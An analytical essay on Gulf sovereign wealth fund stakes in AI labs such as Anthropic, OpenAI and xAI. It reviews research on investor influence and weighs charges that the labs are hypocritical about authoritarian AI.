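*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) is the best-known study of what happens to companies after sovereign wealth funds buy their shares. It compared 1,018 investments by sovereign funds in listed companies with similar investments by private buyers. Share prices rose when either kind of investor bought in, but they rose less for sovereign funds, and the title refers to this gap. Over the next three years, return on assets and sales growth declined at the companies the sovereign funds had invested in.

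The discount was larger when the fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. The paper concludes that political influence reduces a company's value. This fits the labs' preference for small stakes without board seats. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and they may expect interference that never happens.

Other studies looked for signs of influence more directly. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) found that slightly more than half of the companies in its sample later experienced at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence by the fund. These events weren't all harmful, since a company may also get business or favourable decisions from the fund's government. *Friends or Foes?* (Kotter and Lel, 2011) found that sovereign funds resembled passive institutional investors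 and had little effect on how companies were run. Both papers can be right, because a fund can help a company win a contract without changing its management.

There is better evidence that politics affects where the funds invest. *Bilateral Political Relations and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) found that political relations mattered more to whether the funds invested in a country than to how much they invested. Surprisingly, the funds tended to choose countries with which their governments had weaker relations, and Knill, Lee and Mauck infer that the funds' motives were at least partly non-financial. The UAE's investments in American labs don't fit this pattern very well, because the two governments are close.

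*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 investments by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds whose managers included politicians invested more at home, and in industries whose valuations were high and later fell. MGX is also run partly by a politician, since its chairman is a national security adviser, but it invests mostly in the United States. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments and the US Political Process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) found that sovereign funds tended to invest in politically active American companies. That could mean the funds want influence in Washington, or just that politically active companies tend to be large and well connected.

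This evidence makes it hard to believe that sovereign funds care only about returns, but it is much less useful for predicting what MGX would do with 1% or 2% of Anthropic. Most of the studies cover ordinary listed companies, and none covers a frontier lab, where the investor's government may also want chips, data centres and early access to models.

### SoftBank, Uber and Twitter

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, supplied $45 billion of the nearly $100 billion in the Vision Fund, which the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2017 to invest in technology companies. The day after Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, the crown prince told Bloomberg that PIF would put another $45 billion into a second fund. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, cancelled a speech in Riyadh but still went there and met the crown prince. In November, Son condemned the murder and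 said SoftBank would continue to invest the Saudi money. PIF didn't join the second fund.

Masayoshi Son criticised the murder of Jamal Khashoggi while protecting his relationship with Saudi Arabia, as someone worried about soft power would expect. But Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had supplied almost half of Son's Vision Fund, and he had promised to manage its money for years. Dario Amodei doesn't manage money for the Qatar Investment Authority or Abu Dhabi's MGX, and neither supplied close to half of Anthropic's capital.

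Uber is a closer comparison. PIF invested $3.5 billion in it in 2016, for about 5% of the company, and PIF's governor joined the board. In a 2019 interview, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called Khashoggi's murder a mistake and compared it to an accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. He soon apologised. He may have been trying to protect an important shareholder, or he may have just answered badly. Either way, the remark doesn't show that PIF changed anything about Uber's business.

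Twitter's experience suggests that a government may not need shares in a company to get its data. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, one of whom looked up the private data of thousands of users, including dissidents. A Saudi prince's company also owned about 5% of Twitter in 2015, but there is no sign that the shareholding helped the spies. An AI lab that refused all Gulf investment would still face the risk of a government recruiting its employees.

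### What has changed since the labs took the money

No frontier lab is publicly known to have changed a policy, product or position because a Gulf shareholder wanted it to. A few developments could be early signs of influence, though each has another plausible explanation.

Amodei has become somewhat less alarmed in public about data centres in authoritarian countries. In the memo of July 2025, he treated them as a serious danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, he still warned that such governments could seize the data centres on their territory, but said this worried him less than countries like China that develop AI themselves. By then QIA was a shareholder, and MGX would invest a few weeks later. The change in tone may reflect the investors' soft power. It's also possible that his view never changed, since the essay ranked the dangers of AI as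 a whole, while the memo made an argument to staff about one region.

OpenAI has done more things that its Gulf investors would like. It agreed to build in Abu Dhabi, and in early 2026 Semafor reported that it was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. MGX had owned part of OpenAI since 2024. But OpenAI dates its talks about computing power in the UAE to 2023, before MGX existed, and G42, as a business partner, could have asked for a local version even if no Gulf investor owned shares in OpenAI. At xAI, by contrast, the Saudi data centre came before HUMAIN's investment.

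Google and Microsoft don't need a Gulf fund to pay for their models, yet Google is building an AI hub in Saudi Arabia with PIF, and Microsoft has announced $15.2 billion of investment in the UAE, according to Fitzgerald. Gulf governments are attractive customers with land, power and money. That explains most of what OpenAI and xAI have done in the region, and shareholder influence may have played no part.

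Anthropic is the more interesting case because it has resisted what Gulf governments most obviously want, and so far is not known to have agreed to a data centre. Abu Dhabi continues to court American companies. On the day Anthropic listed, Abu Dhabi's investment office held a forum in New York for companies that might expand to the Gulf, and the office's head of technology said it was "privileged to have been associated with this story". Fitzgerald says the forum had nothing to do with the listing. Executives would probably usually experience soft power as invitations like this.

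This record is weak evidence that the investors have no influence. Little more than a year has passed since QIA's first investment, the contracts are secret, and the public wouldn't know if a lab dropped an idea because MGX might dislike it. Better evidence would have to come from internal messages, former employees, or a lab's willingness to offend an investor when the lab had a clear reason to.

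The three labs might have had a reason to speak about the UAE in October 2025, when the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians. United Nations experts had earlier said there were credible allegations that the UAE was arming the group, which the UAE denies. None of the labs appears to have commented, and less than four months later Anthropic announced MGX as a co-lead of its next funding round. AI companies seldom comment on wars in which they have no part, so the labs might well have been silent even without money from Abu Dhabi.

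## Whether taking the money is hypocritical

Anthropic and OpenAI have said little in public about the UAE's politics, but they have often warned that authoritarian governments mustn't lead in AI. Critics think a company can't honestly give that warning while an authoritarian government owns part of it.

### What the labs have said

In July 2024, Sam Altman wrote in the Washington Post article *Who will control the future of AI?* that the world faced a choice between two futures. Either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI, or governments that "don't share our values" would use it to entrench themselves. "There is no third option," he wrote. The only authoritarian states he named were Russia and China. He wanted like-minded countries to form an American-led coalition, and he thought that exporting AI also meant exporting the values behind it.

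Dario Amodei made a similar case that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, summarises his strategy. A coalition of democracies would work closely with AI companies and keep chips and chip-making machines away from autocracies. It would also offer autocracies some of AI's benefits to discourage them from competing.

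Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, arguing that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity. He also described, without quite endorsing it, the view that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China published in May 2026, urges the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that AI could free repressive rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. Anthropic's founders returned to the subject in October, in the letter that opens the company's prospectus. According to Freedom Bunker, a website that quotes the letter at length, they listed "authoritarian abuse" as one of four kinds of AI risk and promised to work with free societies as a "counterweight" to it.

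The table sets these statements beside the state money that reached the same lab at about the same time.

| Lab | Statement | State investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2024: Altman's article | MGX owned shares by the end of the year |
| Anthropic | October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace* | A company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had agreed to buy almost 3% from FTX's estate that spring |
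| OpenAI | May 2025: programme for "democratic AI" abroad | MGX bought more shares during 2025 |
| Anthropic | January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* | QIA had invested in September, and MGX co-led the February round |
| Anthropic | 14 May 2026: *2028* | MGX invested again in the round announced on 28 May |
| Anthropic | October 2026: founders' letter | MGX bought shares in the November offering |

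xAI isn't in the table because it doesn't appear to have campaigned against authoritarian AI.

### The Intercept's charge

The Intercept published the fullest version of the hypocrisy objection in June 2026, pointing out that Anthropic's warnings aren't limited to China. Amodei's 2024 essay was about authoritarians in general, and the May paper treats the Chinese Communist Party as the leading example of a wider danger. Yet the paper doesn't mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic.

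Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who studies the security implications of AI, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, is "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He reasoned that if Anthropic sincerely opposed such surveillance, it would not sell part of itself to a government that practices it. He concluded that Anthropic's arguments are "more based on a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". He thinks the motive is to discourage regulation, because the more Washington sees AI companies' profits as a matter of national security, the less it will want to regulate them.

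He isn't an apologist for China and generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss. The Intercept also concedes that Abu Dhabi's stake is probably small and its influence limited. This doesn't answer the charge of hypocrisy, since an anti-smoking charity would also have to explain taking even a small sum from a tobacco company.

Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept. Its only substantial reply is therefore the one Amodei gave his staff a year earlier.

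### Amodei's reply

Amodei told staff, under the heading "Comms Headaches", that the outside world was "always looking for hypocrisy" and was also "very stupid", according to WIRED. He thought it "perfectly consistent" to support a rule banning everyone from doing something, and then to do it reluctantly if the rule fails and everyone else is doing it.

Logically, he is right. "Nobody should be allowed to do this" doesn't imply "I should refrain even if nobody else does." In 2011 the investor Warren Buffett called for higher taxes on very rich people like himself, and critics told him to write the Treasury a cheque. But Buffett wanted a tax system that raised a lot of money from all the rich, which his own cheque couldn't achieve. Likewise, a state can seek a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until others sign, because disarming alone might get it invaded.

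Amodei's reply works only when the point of the rule depends on other people following it too. It wouldn't excuse a man who campaigned to abolish slavery, lost, and then bought slaves because his neighbours owned them. Slavery wrongs each person enslaved, so the reason for the general ban is also a reason for him not to buy anyone.

He opposed Gulf data centres for both kinds of reason. He feared a race to the bottom, which one company can't stop alone. He also thought it dangerous to hand the supply chain to authoritarian governments, and each large data centre adds to that danger no matter who else is building. Each sale of shares likewise adds to the enrichment of dictators.

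The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined a similar problem in his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Cohen thought that justice makes demands on personal choices as well as on laws, so he didn't think rich egalitarians had done enough just by voting for higher taxes. He gave little weight to the excuse that one person's gift is too small to matter, since it still helps whoever receives it. He gave more weight to the complaint that giving alone is harder than paying a tax that everyone pays, because the lone giver and her children fall behind their peers.

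Amodei similarly complains that OpenAI and xAI would get ahead if Anthropic alone refused Gulf money. How good an excuse this is depends on how far behind Anthropic would have fallen. Anthropic had plenty of other investors, so it risked less than a state that disarms alone, which may be conquered.

Someone who says they would follow a rule only if others did too should also have tried to get that rule adopted. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and other countries have complained ever since that they barely try. Warren Buffett did more in 2012, when he offered to match any voluntary payments to the Treasury by Republican members of Congress. Anthropic could have made a similar offer by promising to refuse Gulf money if OpenAI and xAI did too, but there is no public sign that it did.

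### What Anthropic campaigned for

According to the memo, Anthropic "vociferously pushed" against big data centres in the Middle East. That isn't the same as pushing against Gulf shareholders, and its public record is almost entirely about the supply chain:

- In his 2024 essay Amodei wanted to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment.
- In December 2025 Anthropic's witness at a Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025), who had defended Microsoft's G42 deal as a White House adviser, said that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the United States could control.
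- In January 2026 Amodei opposed selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He also advised caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections.
- In the May 2026 paper Anthropic made three requests. It wanted the government to close loopholes in the chip controls, to stop Chinese labs from copying American models by harvesting their answers, and to promote exports of American AI.

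None of these proposals would limit who may own an American lab. Only Altman mentioned foreign investment rules. In his 2024 article, he asked for clarity about how they would apply as companies built AI systems around the world, but he didn't ask the government to keep Gulf funds out of OpenAI.

So Amodei's reply doesn't cover what Anthropic did. The company sought a general rule against Gulf data centres, then accepted Gulf shareholders, which is a different thing. The reply would be more useful if Anthropic had then built a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

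Anthropic may have lobbied privately against Gulf investment and lost. It refused Saudi money in 2024, which shows that it once cared who its shareholders were. But turning away one investor isn't the same as asking for a rule that binds every lab, and Amodei doesn't claim in the published extracts that Anthropic ever asked for one.

### Inconsistency

People who call a lab hypocritical may mean that its principles are inconsistent, that it doesn't believe what it says, that it has lost the right to criticise others, or that it is misleading the public by leaving something out. The evidence differs a good deal between these charges.

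Anthropic can answer the charge of inconsistency without arguing that everyone else does it. It opposes authoritarian governments controlling powerful AI, and owning about 1% of the shares doesn't give a fund that control. Gulf investment may even serve Anthropic's aim of keeping democracies ahead in AI. In the May paper, Anthropic lists a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" among American labs' strengths, and some of that financing came from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Selling shares to the Gulf states also fits Amodei's 2024 strategy fairly well, since it gives governments some of AI's profits without the means to build it.

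Anthropic also has a reason to treat China differently. Amodei singles it out because it combines skill in AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. If the allegations about G42 are true, the UAE also has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, but it is far behind China in AI. Tokson's comparison is therefore fair about repression, but the UAE is much less likely than China to overtake the United States in AI. Anthropic could believe both that Abu Dhabi represses its people and that the Chinese government is the greater danger to everyone else.

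The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against OpenAI, because it supplies the technology as well as taking the money. Altman describes only two sides, democratic and authoritarian. If "authoritarian" has its usual meaning, the UAE is on the authoritarian side, and OpenAI shouldn't be helping Abu Dhabi's officials run their government with AI. If he meant America's adversaries, OpenAI's conduct is consistent, but "democratic" is the wrong word for what it offers. OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI adds to the problem, because it includes stopping governments from using AI to amass control.

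xAI has hardly any stated principle for its Saudi deals to contradict.

### Insincerity

Tokson's charge is about belief, and a company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its written statements. Anthropic gave up revenue when it barred Chinese-owned companies, and again in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance. According to Freedom Bunker, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of that dispute.

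Amodei also wrote in January 2026 that selling chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Two months earlier, Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips, had agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic. His choice of such a harsh comparison despite that investment suggests that he isn't purely cynical.

Self-interest could explain some of this, because Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and the measures it recommends would hold them back. Tokson's own explanation is that Anthropic mainly wants to avoid regulation. That fits less well, because Amodei has called for laws requiring AI companies to be open about their risks.

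Some critics consider Anthropic dogmatic rather than hypocritical. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's views on China to religious belief and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. If that is right, Anthropic holds those views sincerely, though they may be badly wrong.

Anthropic probably does believe its warnings and also didn't want to give up Gulf investors' money, just as plenty of sincere environmentalists fly. But it has used similar reasoning several times. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained in 2026 why it had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, he said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz found that most of Amodei's proposals for slowing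 down came with the same condition. The company was also founded on similar reasoning. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it calls its decision to build a technology it fears "a calculated bet".

Each of these decisions may be right, but together they suggest that Anthropic won't necessarily follow a rule alone just because it supports that rule for the whole industry. It does sometimes act alone, as the Pentagon dispute showed, so its willingness to accept a disadvantage by itself is a fair guide to how much it cares about an issue. By that measure, it cares a lot about domestic surveillance and rather less about who profits from its shares.

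There is less evidence about what OpenAI believes. In the article where Altman called for a coalition against authoritarian AI, he also asked for government help to build data centres and power plants. OpenAI wanted that help, which gave him a motive to exaggerate but doesn't prove that he was insincere. He did once make a small sacrifice over Saudi Arabia, when he stepped back from Neom's advisory board after Khashoggi's murder.

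### Standing to criticise

A person can be sincere, consistent and right, and still lack the standing to blame others. In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace argues that blaming someone means holding them to a standard, which commits the person blaming to examining their own conduct by it. In his account, a hypocrite doesn't do this and treats other people as open to blame but himself as protected from it, which denies that they are his moral equals. He can recover his standing by admitting his own fault.

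Anthropic doesn't jail dissidents or spy on minorities, so it clearly can still criticise the Chinese government for repression. But in a 2006 essay on who can condemn terrorists, Cohen pointed out that people can silence a critic by replying either "you did it too" or "you are involved in it yourself". The second reply has some force if Anthropic condemns surveillance in the Gulf, because it shares its profits with a fund whose chairman faces allegations of running such surveillance. The reply has more force against OpenAI, which sells AI to the government itself.

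Amodei's criticism of chip exports is harder to reconcile with taking Gulf money. Some people who want to sell chips to China argue that China will get them from somebody anyway. Amodei thinks this is a terrible argument, but in his memo he excuses doing business with Gulf dictators partly because everyone else does. Nvidia could reasonably ask why chip companies can't use the same excuse.

Amodei has a good answer, which is that chips give a government new power and a small shareholding gives it very little. But Wallace would want Anthropic to apply its standard to itself openly, and Anthropic has made this argument only in a message meant for staff. Anthropic has also lost most of its standing to criticise OpenAI or xAI for having Gulf shareholders, though it doesn't seem to have criticised them for this in public. xAI has little standing to lose because it has done little criticising.

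### Silence

Anthropic disclosed its Gulf investors, QIA and MGX, in its funding announcements, but didn't mention them where it warned about authoritarian governments. People who had read only the founders' letter, with its promise of a "counterweight", would reasonably assume that Anthropic kept its distance from such governments. The founders also told buyers that everyone who owns the stock "becomes part of that effort" to steer the technology, and the owners came to include MGX in November.

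Leaving out a fact misleads readers when they would expect to be told it. A lab writing about chip smuggling needn't list its shareholders, but a company that presents itself as a defender of democracy should expect readers to want to know that two hereditary monarchies own part of it. The May paper needed only a paragraph explaining that the stakes were small and why Anthropic thought they were safe.

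Some of the silence may have innocent reasons. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that in October the company declined to answer a columnist's questions about the prospectus, citing rules that limit what companies say while they are selling shares to the public. Anthropic had been preparing to list for months before that, but it still published a long policy paper in May, and the preparations can't explain why it gave no public defence in 2025. Amodei wrote that people close to the technology should "simply tell the truth about the situation humanity is in". He meant the dangers of AI, but it would be odd to leave out his own company's dealings with the governments he warns about.

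The charge of silence is the best-supported of the charges against Anthropic. OpenAI has been much more open about its Gulf partners and actively publicizes its deals, so the charge applies mainly to its unpublished contracts. Its more serious fault is using the label "democratic AI". xAI and HUMAIN also announced their deals, but they have published few of the terms.

### What hypocrisy changes

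Proof that a lab was hypocritical wouldn't show that it was wrong to take the money. A seller's speeches about freedom don't affect whether selling shares to MGX is harmful, and if the sale is wrong, xAI's silence about authoritarianism doesn't excuse xAI. A lab could also stop being hypocritical by no longer warning about authoritarian AI, but hardly any critic of Gulf investment would consider that an improvement. Misleading people is wrong in itself, but a lab can correct that by telling them the truth, without returning the money.

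Hypocrisy matters more for whether people should believe the lab. Some of Anthropic's case on China depends on public facts. For example, it cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which analysts can check whatever they think of Anthropic. But it also asks lawmakers to accept claims they can't easily check, such as how much Chinese labs have copied from its models, so they have to rely partly on the company's word.

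Anthropic's opponents already prefer to discuss its motives. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed". The paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls, according to The Decoder. Those opponents would have attacked Anthropic even if it had no Gulf shareholders, but MGX's stake gives them a stronger criticism, that Anthropic objects to authoritarian governments only when those governments compete with it.

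The shareholding also makes Anthropic's advice harder to interpret. In 2025 Amodei told staff that large Gulf data centres were dangerous. In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic supported exporting American AI around the world and didn't discuss the Gulf. It may have decided that China mattered more, or that it couldn't win the argument about the Gulf. But a senator reading the paper can't rule out that Anthropic left the Gulf out to avoid offending an investor two weeks before a $65 billion funding round.
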